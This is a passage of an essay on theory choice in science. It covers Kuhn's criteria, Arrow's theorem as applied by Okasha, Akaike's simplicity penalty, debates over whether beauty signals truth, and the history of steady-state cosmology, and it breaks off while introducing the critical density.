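Kuhn's criterion of consistency includes fit with the inherited framework, and his criterion of simplicity is close to what Keas calls unification. Kuhn agreed with his critics that scientists share these criteria and need them. But he thought they do not determine which theory to choose, because each one is vague and they often conflict.

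Kuhn's example of vagueness is the simplicity of Copernicus's system. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work with his system as with Ptolemy's. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain roughly why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn thought this second kind of simplicity was vital to Kepler and Galileo, though professional astronomers, who spent their time calculating positions, would more naturally have judged simplicity by the amount of calculation required.

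The same two systems show how criteria conflict. Simplicity of the second kind favoured Copernicus, while consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted physics of falling stones, water pumps and clouds required the Earth to stand still. Even accuracy can favour different theories, depending on which facts are considered. In the eighteenth century, chemists who rejected the oxygen theory believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more.

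Kuhn concluded that two scientists can accept the same criteria and the same evidence, choose different theories, and both be rational. In his view the criteria work like values. People who value both free speech and public safety can still disagree about a particular law. He also thought such disagreement helps science, because some scientists will take a risk on a new theory while others stay with the old one. This argument is stronger for disagreement about which theories to pursue than about which to accept.

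Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects that Kuhn never says why the criteria should lead anyone towards the truth. People can choose their values, but which criteria pick out true theories depends on what the world is like. Asked why science succeeds so well at prediction, Kuhn said he had "no answer at all", since an answer would mean solving the problem of induction, the problem of what justifies reasoning from past cases to new ones. Norton replies that Kuhn could have said something without solving it. For example, an inconsistent theory must contain at least one false statement, so anyone who wants the truth has a reason to avoid inconsistency. Norton is right that Kuhn's lecture leaves this gap, but Kuhn's account of why scientists disagree does not depend on filling it.

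### Virtues as voters

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria and no means of singling out the right one. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) raised the worse possibility that there is no acceptable way. He first treats vagueness within a criterion as a conflict between criteria. If "simplicity" could mean either less calculation or fewer circles, scientists can treat these as two separate criteria and then only have to weigh them.

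Okasha then compares the choice of a theory to an election in which the criteria are the voters and the theories are the candidates. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule can combine the voters' rankings into one overall ranking and also meet four modest conditions. For theories, the conditions are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an overall ranking, whatever rankings the criteria supply.
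- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion ranks one theory above another, the rule does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two, not on where they place a third.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion always prevails over the rest.

Majority voting shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose that three criteria rank theories A, B and C like this:

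| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on accuracy and scope, B beats theory C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each theory loses to another by two criteria to one, so a majority vote among the criteria can't rank them. If scientists compared two of the theories and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win, so the result would depend on which theory was proposed last.

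Awarding points avoids the circle but breaks the independence condition. If a theory gets two points for each first place and one for each second place, A, B and C all tie on three. Now suppose new data change the accuracy ranking to A, C, B. A then has three points, B two and C four. A has moved ahead of B, although their order relative to each other is unchanged on every criterion. Arrow's theorem shows that any other rule based only on rankings must also break at least one of the conditions.

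### Ways around Arrow's theorem

The problem disappears when there are only two theories, because majority voting then meets all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples involve two theories, but scientists often have more options. Kaufmann compared three models of the electron. Astronomers around 1600 could choose Ptolemy's system, Copernicus's or Tycho's compromise, in which the other planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

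Someone who thinks only data should count might drop the non-dictatorship condition, let accuracy decide, and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that measurements contain errors. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can usually pass exactly through ten measured points, errors included, but it will often predict the eleventh point worse than a smoother curve, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*. A scientist who wants accurate predictions therefore has to accept a slightly worse fit to the existing data. The objection matters less when a theory misses by much more than the measurement error, as Kepler's circular orbit did.

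Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen, who noticed that Arrow's voters say which candidate they prefer but not by how much. Sen showed that a rule can meet Arrow's conditions if it uses the strength of each voter's preferences and can also compare one voter's gains with another's. The invented scores below give the same three rankings as before.

| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope | Sum | Sum with scope × 10 | Product | Product with simplicity squared |
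|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 44 | **120** | 480 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 34 | 96 | **576** |
| C | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | **47** | 40 | 200 |

Adding the scores puts A first. But if someone measures scope in a unit ten times smaller, every scope score becomes ten times larger and C comes first. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a change of unit multiplies every theory's total by the same number and doesn't change their order. Multiplication requires each scale to have a true zero, so that "10 percent less scope but 15 percent more accuracy" makes sense.

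The last column shows that the choice of rule remains unsettled. A scientist who cares more about simplicity can square the simplicity score before multiplying. This rule meets the conditions just as well, and it ranks B first. Okasha accepts that avoiding Arrow's result in this way brings back Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no agreed way to choose among them.

Bayes' rule needs more than rankings, because it multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability that the theory gives to the data. Suppose theories T and U give the data probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. If their priors are 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.06 and 0.08, so U is more probable given the data. If the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, which rank the theories in the same order, the products are 0.09 and 0.02, so T is more probable.

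Stegenga, in a 2015 reply to Okasha, objects that Kuhn's criteria no longer appear in this example. Simplicity and fruitfulness presumably help determine the prior, so whoever sets the prior has already weighed them somehow. Okasha answers that he only wanted to show how richer information avoids Arrow's result. He succeeds, but Stegenga's point matters for Kuhn's question because Bayes' rule provides no way to combine simplicity, scope and fruitfulness into a prior. The two also agree that scientists often lack suitable scales. Scientists can count a model's adjustable numbers, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure a theory's fruitfulness.

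Grades need less precision than scores. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes using the same set of words to judge theories on every criterion. Boyer-Kassem (2026) takes up a similar idea in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. In the example above, scientists might call C's accuracy "poor" and everything else "good", which would be a reason to put C last. They would still have to decide whether poor accuracy is worse than poor scope.

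Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects Arrow's condition that a rule must work for every possible set of rankings. A voter could have had different preferences, but Ptolemy's theory could not have needed fewer circles than it does. New data can change which of two theories is more accurate, but not which is simpler. Morreau illustrates this with an imaginary science that has seven theories, judged by simplicity and fit with data. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so Arrow's condition requires the rule to work for 47,293², or about 2.2 billion, pairs of rankings. At most 511 of these pairs can occur, one for each possible set of data.

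Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, concedes the point but replies that a similar theorem might hold even for the rankings that remain. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and neither produces ties, some rule meets the other conditions. But among any three theories, that rule lets a single criterion decide at least one pair. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, a later philosopher pointed to a proof that Morreau's restriction avoids the impossibility.

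Morreau's argument does not remove the circle of A, B and C, however, because the circle comes from one particular set of rankings and can occur even if the simplicity ranking could never have been different. Morreau shows that a rule need not cover impossible cases, but scientists still need a sensible rule for the possible ones. He also proves that an impossibility returns if the theories are varied enough and the rule must be neutral, meaning that it ranks two pairs of theories the same way whenever they show the same pattern of advantages. Nobody has shown whether real theories are that varied. Scientists might reasonably reject neutrality across fields, since simplicity could deserve more weight in physics than in ecology.

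### How scientists still come to agree

Arrow's theorem therefore does not show that choosing a theory is irrational. Kuhn's version of the problem remains, and it raises the question of why scientists so often end up with the same theory if they may weigh the criteria differently.

One answer, which the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene found in Kuhn, is that arguments for one theory accumulate until scientists favor it however they weigh the criteria. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* objects that the arguments may accumulate only because people have already moved to that theory and are working on it. It suggests that scientists agree when one theory is better on every criterion, and gives Newton's physics against Descartes's as an example. The suggestion is sound, but such cases are probably rare, and this may not be one of them. Descartes explained the motion of the planets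 by matter pushing on matter, and many natural philosophers thought any acceptable explanation had to work that way. Newton's gravity acted across empty space by no known mechanism.

Physicists can accept a theory that is not the best on every criterion if the data favour it strongly enough. A Bayes factor of a million in a theory's favour would persuade both a physicist who began at 100 to 1 against it and one who began at 10,000 to 1 against it because they cared more about its ugliness. They would still weigh ugliness differently, but they would prefer the same theory. Something like this happened in January 1957, when experiments showed that weak interactions violate parity.

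### What scientists say and write

Kuhn relied on historical examples, which might not be typical. Schindler (2022), in *Theoretical Virtues*, instead surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers. The three groups ranked the virtues in very similar orders. All three also preferred *syntactic parsimony* (few and concise basic principles) to *ontological parsimony* (few kinds of thing). The groups differed over whether simplicity is a reason to think a theory true. Social scientists were particularly inclined to say that it is, unlike philosophers.

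Schindler concludes that theory choice is much more determinate than some have suggested. A shared ranking of the virtues does narrow the choice, but it does not determine how much of one virtue to give up for another. Suppose two scientists both put accuracy first, simplicity second and scope third, and each weights the invented scores by raising them to powers before multiplying. Theory A wins with powers of 3, 2 and 1, but B wins with powers of 5, 4 and 1. The disagreement Kuhn described can therefore persist between scientists who rank the virtues identically.

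For *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi searched the publications in nine subjects on JSTOR, a digital library of journals and books, in December 2019. He counted how often words for seven virtues, such as "accurate", "consistent" and "simple", appeared within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". The table gives the most frequently mentioned virtue in four of the subjects. Each percentage is out of the publications that use the word at the top of the column.

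| Subject | Publications | "Theory" | "Hypothesis" | "Model" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5,493 | Simplicity, 19% | Simplicity, 7% | Simplicity, 26% |
| Astronomy | 18,137 | Simplicity, 6% | Consistency, 6% | Accuracy, 23% |
| Chemistry | 761 | Simplicity, 10% | Consistency, 3% | Simplicity, 21% |
| Biological sciences | 1,300,469 | Simplicity, 3% | Consistency, 9% | Simplicity and accuracy, 12% each |

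In psychology and sociology, consistency came first for both theories and hypotheses. Mizrahi concludes that scientists appeal to the virtues in print, but not very often, and that they mention accuracy, consistency and simplicity most.

The counts are a rough guide, because the search did not take into account how the words were used. One of Mizrahi's own examples of a mention of simplicity is an astronomer's statement that "the simplest hypothesis" about certain radio sources fails. "Simplified" and "simply" also counted, although a physicist who describes a model as simplified may be admitting a limitation. When scientists call their results "consistent with the hypothesis", they usually mean that the data agree with it, which is closer to Kuhn's accuracy than to his consistency. This may explain why consistency appears so often with "hypothesis". The physics sample is also tiny compared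 with the number of papers physicists publish.

The study also can't measure how often scientists appeal to beauty, because Mizrahi counted "elegant" and "elegance" as words for simplicity. One of his examples is a sentence saying that a hypothesis about child-rearing "elegantly documents a mechanism", which may mean that the hypothesis is simple, satisfying or merely well presented.

Together, the two studies suggest that scientists can mention simplicity often without treating it as evidence. Physicists mention it more than any other virtue, but in Schindler's survey mainly social scientists saw it as a sign of truth. One likely reason is that simple theories and models are easier to work with, so physicists can value simplicity when deciding what to pursue without thinking it makes a theory more probable.

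Neither study could show that the preferences are good guides to the truth, even if every scientist shared them. That would require comparing the preferences with how the theories turned out. Widely shared beliefs can be false, as when astronomers agreed for many centuries that the planets must move uniformly in circles, and when physicists in 1956 agreed almost as widely that the laws of nature are the same for left and right.

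## Whether simplicity and beauty point to truth, 1980 to 2025

Physicists can have good reasons to start with a simple theory even if simple theories are no more likely to be true. *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the example of Edwin Hubble, who proposed in 1929 that distant galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance. If this straight-line relation was wrong, new measurements would probably show it soon, whereas a curve with many adjustable numbers could have been made to fit them. It therefore made sense to try the straight line first, whether or not nature is simple. Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity and beauty are also reasons to believe a theory.

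### Using a theory without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that simplicity and beauty do not point to truth. In his view, science aims at *empirical adequacy*, which means agreement with all past and future observations in a theory's domain. A physicist can accept a theory as empirically adequate without believing what it says about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. Simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use the theory, but they bear on belief only if they help make it consistent or empirically adequate.

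Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, reports one of van Fraassen's arguments. If explanatory power were valuable in itself, scientists would add to a theory whatever made it explain more. But they often refuse to enlarge a theory when the addition predicts nothing new. Probability theory also favours caution. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory need not be true, so

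**P(theory is true) ≤ P(theory is empirically adequate).**

Believing in the electrons as well as the predictions therefore adds a risk of error, however elegant the theory is.

Realists, who think that successful theories are probably true even about unobservable things, can object that believing a theory to be empirically adequate already goes far beyond the data. Infinitely many theories fit all past observations and disagree about the next one. Anyone who expects a theory to keep working has preferred it to those rivals, often because it is simpler. If simplicity can support a belief about future measurements, it is unclear why it can't support a belief about electrons. Van Fraassen's general answer is that reasonable people may differ in how far they go beyond the evidence, which permits the realist's position as well as his own more cautious one.

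Mohammadian tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that scientific theorizing aims to produce theories with as many virtues as possible, each to the highest possible degree. The philosopher Carl Hempel had proposed something similar, and in 1983 Kuhn called Hempel's formulation an improvement on his own. Truth alone seems too weak an aim, since geologists who measured billions of grains of sand on one beach would collect many truths but hardly advance science.

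Mohammadian also argues that realists in particular should adopt this aim. The example is the scanning electron microscope, which makes images by steering a beam of electrons across a specimen. To build one, engineers need a theory of the electron that is consistent, accurate, broad and fruitful, and that predicts how electrons will affect the specimen. The theory's virtues thus help physicists detect and manipulate electrons, and this success justifies believing that electrons have the properties the theory describes.

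The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support elegance, because the virtues Mohammadian finds in the microscope example do not include simplicity or beauty. Even those virtues are necessary for detection but not sufficient, since detection also requires experiments. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to this way of speaking. People value a goal for its own sake, so calling simplicity a goal distracts from whether it leads to the truth.

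### Extra parameters and noise

Statistics provides one clear case in which simplicity helps. A model with fewer adjustable parameters is less likely to overfit, which means fitting random variation as if it were a pattern. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew their colleagues' attention to this case in 1994, according to *The Material Theory of Induction*.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to correct for overfitting. Let L be the probability that a model gives to the data when its adjustable parameters have their best-fitting values, and let d be the number of those parameters. With natural logarithms, and leaving out a factor that does not affect the comparison, the score is

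**Akaike score = log L − d**

and the model with the higher score is expected to predict better. The penalty is one unit per parameter for the following reason. On the data used for fitting, the best-fitting value beats the true value by an average of half a unit of log L, because it follows the noise. On new data from the same source, it does worse than the true value by an average of half a unit. Subtracting both halves estimates how well the model will do on new data.

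Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times. In one model, the chance of heads is fixed at one half, so there are no adjustable parameters. In the other, the chance of heads can take any value and is set to the fraction of heads observed.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair coin: score | Adjustable coin: log L | Adjustable coin: score | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −69.31 | −69.31 | −70.31 | Fair |
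| 57 | −69.31 | −68.33 | −69.33 | Fair |
| 58 | −69.31 | −68.03 | −69.03 | Adjustable |
| 60 | −69.31 | −67.30 | −68.30 | Adjustable |

The adjustable model never fits worse than the fair-coin model, but it scores better only when there are at least 58 heads or 58 tails. This standard is lenient, since a fair coin produces such a result about 13 percent of the time.

Van Fraassen could accept this reason for preferring fewer parameters, because it concerns prediction. Norton thinks the usual emphasis on prediction understates the value of the score, which is designed to find the true distribution. For example, an archaeologist mapping bone fragments may want to know whether they came from one source or two, even if there are no more fragments to predict.

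But the Akaike score does not measure elegance, because it counts parameters regardless of where they came from. Newton's law with an adjustable exponent fitted Mercury's orbit 1.24 times better than Einstein's theory did. The logarithm of 1.24 is about 0.2, less than the one-unit penalty for the extra parameter, so Einstein's theory scores better. But if someone declares the best-fitting exponent to be a law of nature, it no longer counts as a parameter, and the altered law scores better by 0.2. Norton gives a general version of this trick and points out that the method cannot detect it. The Occam factor cannot detect it either, and only the prior odds can correct for it.

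Akaike's derivation of the score also assumes a large set of noisy data and a true hypothesis somewhere within the model. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper described cases in which the chosen hypothesis fails outside the range of the data, and Norton replies that this is expected when the truth lies outside the models considered. The reply is fair, but it limits what the score can show about theory choice in general. Forster and Sober had extended their argument to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, but Norton objects that the simplicity of Copernicus's system had little to do with noise.

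### Simplicity as shorthand for background knowledge

Norton thinks that a sound appeal to simplicity, when offered as a reason for belief, is shorthand for facts about the particular case. If a beach has a single line of bird footprints, alternating left and right, people infer that one bird made them, rather than two one-legged birds hopping along together. If tracks criss-cross the whole beach, most people infer a flock. Both inferences rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. A rule to assume as few causes as possible would fit the first inference but not the second, because it would favour a single bird in both cases.

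A general rule to assume few causes is also hard to state. A gas could count as one continuous fluid or as about 10²⁴ molecules, but a continuous fluid can be divided into infinitely many parts, so it isn't obvious which description involves fewer things. Newton's version of the rule was to assign the same cause to similar effects as far as possible. It worked when he identified the force that holds the Moon in its orbit with the gravity that makes stones fall, because the Moon's matter behaves like the Earth's. But it misled him about the light of the Sun and of a kitchen fire, because the Sun shines by nuclear fusion rather than combustion.

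How simple a theory's equations seem depends on the mathematical language they are written in. In 1920 the astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that relativity was too complicated for him to understand. By 1973 a standard textbook said that general relativity had "the simplest, most elegant geometric foundation" of any physical theory. This judgment depended on writing the theory in a geometric language that needs no coordinates, in which Newton's theory looks complicated.

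One objection is that the background facts need support too. People learned about birds by generalising from the birds they had seen, and such generalising may itself require a preference for simple patterns. Norton replies that the simple argument behind the traditional problem of induction applies to universal rules of inference, and that it creates no comparable problem for inferences that rest on particular facts. Even if this reply fails, his examples show that counting causes is not enough, and they suggest that simplicity is least reliable where physicists know least about the subject, which is often where they have little else to guide them.

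### Taste that follows success

James McAllister asks how scientists come to find some theories beautiful in the first place. McAllister (1989), in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*, separates signs of truth, such as consistency and accurate prediction, from signs of beauty, such as simplicity, symmetry and the possibility of picturing what a theory describes. He argues that a scientific community learns its taste from experience, by a process he calls the *aesthetic induction*. Each aesthetic property P gets a weight

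**W = C × D**

where D is the degree of empirical success of the theories that have had the property and C is a constant. If theories that physicists can picture do well, physicists come to like picturable theories. If abstract theories then do better, their taste gradually changes. Architecture offers a comparison. Iron looked unsuitable for monuments when the Eiffel Tower went up in 1889, and people came to admire it after it had proved useful.

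McAllister's account predicts that scientists learn to like a theory's style only after the theory has worked, so a radically new theory should look ugly at first. McAllister regards a scientific revolution as a break in taste, in which scientists give up their aesthetic standards but keep their empirical ones. The reception of Kepler's ellipse fits this account well, and so does the change in general relativity's reputation between 1920 and 1973.

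Hendrik Lorentz's reaction to general relativity fits McAllister's prediction of a lag less well. Before his death in 1928, Lorentz wrote that the theory had "the very highest degree of aesthetic merit", although it had passed very few tests by then. McAllister can answer that physicists had already learned to like economical theories from thermodynamics and Ernst Mach's version of mechanics. That may be right, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because almost any new theory resembles older ones in some ways and not in others.

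Montano (2013), in *Beauty in science*, objects that success hardly changes some tastes. For centuries, mathematicians have disliked proofs that work through many separate cases, though such proofs are sound and have produced important results. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by checking almost 2,000 cases with a computer, and mathematicians still cite the proof as an ugly one. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, is extremely successful, yet many physicists call it ugly. Montano also points out that the aesthetic induction is not strictly an induction, since forming a preference differs from inferring that the next theory of the same kind will succeed.

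McAllister's paper contains a partial reply, which is that scientists have always praised simplicity but have meant different things by it. Copernicus wanted uniform circles. John Dalton, who revived the atomic theory, expected atoms to combine in the simplest numbers, so he wrongly concluded that water has one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Mach wanted to do without atoms altogether. Their taste may therefore have changed even though they kept using the same word. This reply doesn't apply to proofs by cases, because mathematicians' dislike of them has stayed much the same throughout.

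Montano therefore proposes a different rule for how the weight of a property changes:

**W(now) = (1 − R) × C × A + R × W(before)**

A measures how likely an experienced person is to approve of the property. R, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the preference resists change. Suppose C is 1, A is 0.8 and the old weight is 0.2. The weight rises to 0.8 if R is 0, but only to 0.26 if R is 0.9. Montano suggests that some preferences resist change because they depend on built-in emotional responses, much as people are born disliking bitter tastes.

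The new rule can describe both changing and fixed tastes, though this is partly because anyone can choose R to fit the history of each property. Montano offers the rule only as an illustration. It also weakens the connection between beauty and truth, because A measures approval rather than empirical success. Montano accepts that the new model cannot guarantee the rationality of aesthetic judgments as firmly as McAllister's was meant to.

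In *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, Kuipers defends McAllister with the *mere-exposure effect*, a finding from experimental psychology that people tend to like music, pictures or written characters more after repeated exposure, at least until they get bored. Kuipers suggests that empirical success strengthens the effect, so that scientists come to like the features of theories that keep working. An aesthetic feature could then be a modest sign of truth, to be used more cautiously than a successful explanation. But Kuipers acknowledges that psychologists had not tested whether success strengthens the effect. If exposure alone can produce liking, physicists might find a theory beautiful mainly because they have studied it for years.

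### How confident Einstein could be

Einstein reportedly said that if the 1919 eclipse had gone against general relativity, he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Speed*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such confidence can be justified before a decisive test. He builds on another essay, *Einstein's Arrogance*, which measures evidence in bits. Each bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis.

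Picking one hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. That much evidence raises the odds of the right hypothesis from 1 in 100 million to slightly better than even, and another 10 bits raise them to about 1,400 to 1. Someone with enough evidence to single out the right theory therefore needs only a little more to be nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein probably had more evidence than he needed to think of general relativity.

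According to Yudkowsky, most of this evidence came from laws that physicists already knew. Einstein had noticed, for instance, that no experiment in a closed room reveals how fast the room is moving, and he looked for a law of gravity with the same character. On this account, his sense of what a law should look like was a kind of knowledge about physics. This is close to Norton's view, and the background fact here is the form of the known laws.

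Yudkowsky's inference that someone who thinks of a theory already has strong evidence for it is the weak point. With 17 bits of evidence, a theorist could cut the 100 million hypotheses to about 760 and then choose one by taste or luck. If 760 theorists each chose a different one, one of them would be right, and the other 759 might feel just as confident. On how Einstein knew he had reasoned correctly, Yudkowsky advises critics to wait until a confident person is wrong. Einstein himself became an example with his unified field theories, which he developed with the same taste but without success. Yudkowsky's argument shows that early confidence can be justified, but it gives no reliable way to tell at the time when it is.

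### Counting the successes

The most common argument for trusting beauty is that it has worked before. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg, who helped unify electromagnetism with the weak force, compared physicists to horse trainers. A trainer who calls a racehorse beautiful is drawing on years of seeing which horses win, and Weinberg thought that physicists' successes and failures train their taste for theories in the same way.

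The tastes of scientists in different fields give this some support. Weinberg admired inevitability, as in Einstein's theory, which requires gravity to follow an inverse-square law, whereas Newton could have chosen a different law. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould told the same television interviewer that he found beauty in irregularity and unrepeatable accidents. Each man's taste suits his own field, so a physicist's taste may be a poor guide to phenomena very different from those he has studied.

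Michael Strevens compares successes and failures of beauty as a guide to truth in *The War Against Beauty*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine* (2020). In 1821 the entomologist William Sharp Macleay proposed the quinarian system, in which every group of animals consists of five smaller groups, each of which consists of five more, and so on down to species. When naturalists could find only three groups of birds of prey, they predicted that two more would turn up. The young Charles Darwin filled more than 80 pages of his notebooks trying to reconcile the system with evolution before he gave up. By 1838 it was falling out of favour, because naturalists had often forced animals into the pattern.

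In the early 1960s the physicist Murray Gell-Mann arranged the known relatives of the proton and neutron into symmetrical groups. One group had ten places, and nine were filled after experimenters announced two new particles in July 1962. Gell-Mann then predicted the charge and mass of the tenth particle, which experimenters at Brookhaven National Laboratory found in 1964. The patterns also led him to propose quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

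The naturalists and Gell-Mann both saw a gap in an attractive pattern and predicted that something would fill it. Strevens thinks that the successes of aesthetic reasoning are too frequent and important to dismiss, and recommends tracking how well each kind of beauty has guided scientists in each field. Symmetry might be a reliable guide in particle physics but not in the classification of animals.

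Such a score would be hard to keep fairly, because people remember successes better than failures. Suppose physicists propose 200 theories they find beautiful and 200 they find plain, and 10 of each succeed, so beauty doesn't predict success. If historians describe all 10 beautiful successes but only 2 of the 190 beautiful failures, their readers will think that 83 percent of beautiful theories succeed, when only 5 percent do. Yudkowsky similarly warns that history records the people who reached the truth first and leaves out many others who tried.

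If McAllister is right about taste, even a complete record could mislead. Suppose that 5 of the 10 plain theories that succeeded came to seem beautiful because they worked. The record would show 15 successes among 205 beautiful theories, or 7.3 percent, and 5 among 195 plain ones, or 2.6 percent. Beauty would seem to almost triple the chance of success, even though scientists' initial judgments of beauty had not predicted it. A fair test would have to use aesthetic judgments that scientists recorded before they knew the results, and include the theories that failed.

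Defenders can reply that selective memory doesn't explain everything. If 1,000 theorists each picked at random from 100 million hypotheses, the chance that any of them would be right would be only 1 in 100,000. Yudkowsky makes this point about Einstein, who succeeded several times. This shows that successful theorists were not guessing blindly, but their guidance need not have come from beauty. Einstein already knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, and Gell-Mann could draw on the measured properties of many particles. To show that beauty also helped, one would have to compare beautiful theories with plain ones that fitted the same facts equally well.

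### Beauty in private and evidence in public

Strevens thinks that beauty contains useful information but that science benefits from keeping it out of published arguments. Under what he calls the *iron rule*, only empirical testing counts in official scientific argument. Gell-Mann said in an informal talk that beauty was a chief criterion for choosing the correct hypothesis, but he did not appeal to it in his papers on the particle groups. Physicists may use their taste to decide what to work on and even what to believe privately, but they have to produce data to persuade other physicists.

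Strevens admits that the rule is irrational, and compares it to throwing away an unopened envelope that probably contains valuable information. He defends it because it changes how physicists behave. If those who love beautiful ideas could win an argument by praising a theory's symmetry, they might stop there. The rule makes them do the slow work of looking for predictions and testing them.

Physicists may not follow the rule strictly, since Mizrahi found frequent mentions of simplicity in their publications. Strevens could answer that many of these mentions describe convenient models and don't treat simplicity as evidence. It is also hard to know how much the rule has helped science, because there is no modern science without it for comparison. But how much physicists lose by leaving beauty out of their published arguments depends on how well beauty predicts success, which nobody has measured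 fairly. If beauty's track record is weaker than it looks, they lose less than Strevens supposes.

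## Dark energy and the universes cosmologists preferred, 1948 to 2026

A fair test of physicists' taste needs judgments they recorded before they knew the answer, and cosmology has several. Twice in the twentieth century, leading cosmologists favoured a model of the universe largely on principle, when they could measure very little that would test it. Observations later ruled out both models, although part of the reasoning behind the second was right.

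### The steady-state universe

In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, all at Cambridge, proposed that the universe has always looked much as it does now. Most cosmologists already assumed that it looks roughly the same from every place. Bondi and Gold extended this assumption to every time and called the result the *perfect cosmological principle*. In the rival theory, which Hoyle nicknamed the Big Bang, the universe had expanded from a hot, dense beginning.

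Galaxies are moving apart, so the density can stay the same only if new matter appears. The principle fixes how much. The expansion rate H must be constant, which makes distances grow as e^(Ht) and volumes as e^(3Ht). To keep the density ρ steady, matter has to appear in each unit of volume at the rate

**3Hρ**

With modern values, this is about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years. That is too little for any laboratory to detect, so critics who objected that the theory violated conservation of energy could not show that it was wrong.

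Bondi and Gold argued that the laws of physics might depend on the state of the universe, so physicists could trust those laws in the distant past only if the universe had not changed. Their steady-state theory also avoided an unexplained beginning and had almost nothing to adjust. Some evidence favored it too, because the expansion rate accepted in 1948 implied that the Big Bang would have happened about 2 billion years ago, but geologists had dated the Earth at more than 3 billion. The theory lost much of this advantage in the 1950s, when astronomers found that galaxies were much farther away than they had thought, which meant that the Big Bang would have happened earlier.

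Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025), in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, recount a 1953 debate in which Gerald Whitrow denied that cosmology was a science, because too much of it depended on "opinion and personal taste". Bondi replied that scientists may disagree about the answer as long as they agree about "the means of deciding what is correct". His own theory met this standard well because it predicted that distant galaxies, which telescopes show as they were billions of years ago, would look, on average, like nearby ones.

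Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge tested this by counting radio sources. If sources of equal power fill space evenly, a telescope that can detect sources of brightness S sees them out to a distance proportional to 1/√S. Their number is proportional to the volume, so

**N ∝ S^(−1.5)**

and a telescope ten times as sensitive should find about 32 times as many. In the steady-state theory it should find fewer than that, because the expansion weakens the light and radio waves of distant sources. In 1955 Ryle announced an exponent of about −3, which would mean 1,000 times as many. Astronomers in Sydney surveyed part of the same sky and could not find most of the faint sources, which were largely blends produced by the Cambridge instrument. Hoyle and his colleagues had been right to doubt the result. But by 1961 Ryle had better data with an exponent of about −1.8, or 63 times as many sources, which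 still indicated that they had been more common in the past.

In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Laboratories, reported faint microwaves from every direction, with a temperature of 3.5 ± 1 degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted in 1948 that a hot beginning would leave radiation at about 5 degrees. Astronomers also found far more helium than stars could have made, which agreed with calculations for the Big Bang. Hoyle and a few others suggested that dust had turned starlight into microwaves. This auxiliary assumption became very hard to defend in 1990, when the COBE satellite showed that the radiation has almost exactly the spectrum of a body at a single temperature. Starlight that dust had absorbed at many different times should have produced a mixture of temperatures.

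Most cosmologists had abandoned the steady-state theory long before then. Dennis Sciama, one of its main defenders, gave it up in 1966, though Hoyle never fully did. The theory had still been worth pursuing, because it gave observers definite predictions to test. It also had no hot beginning in which the elements could form, so Hoyle worked out how stars make most of them, an explanation physicists still accept.

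### The preference for a critical density

Once cosmologists had accepted the Big Bang, they wanted to know how much matter the universe contains. In general relativity the expansion rate obeys

**H² = (8πG/3)ρ − kc²/R² + Λc²/3**

where ρ is the density of matter, the middle term describes the curvature of space, and Λ is the *cosmological constant*. Einstein introduced Λ in 1917 to allow a universe that neither expands nor contracts, and dropped it in 1931 after Hubble's discovery of the expansion. Without Λ, space is flat only if the density has the *critical* value 3H²/8πG, now about five or six hydrogen atoms per cubic metre. Cosmologists write the density of matter as a fraction of this, Ω.

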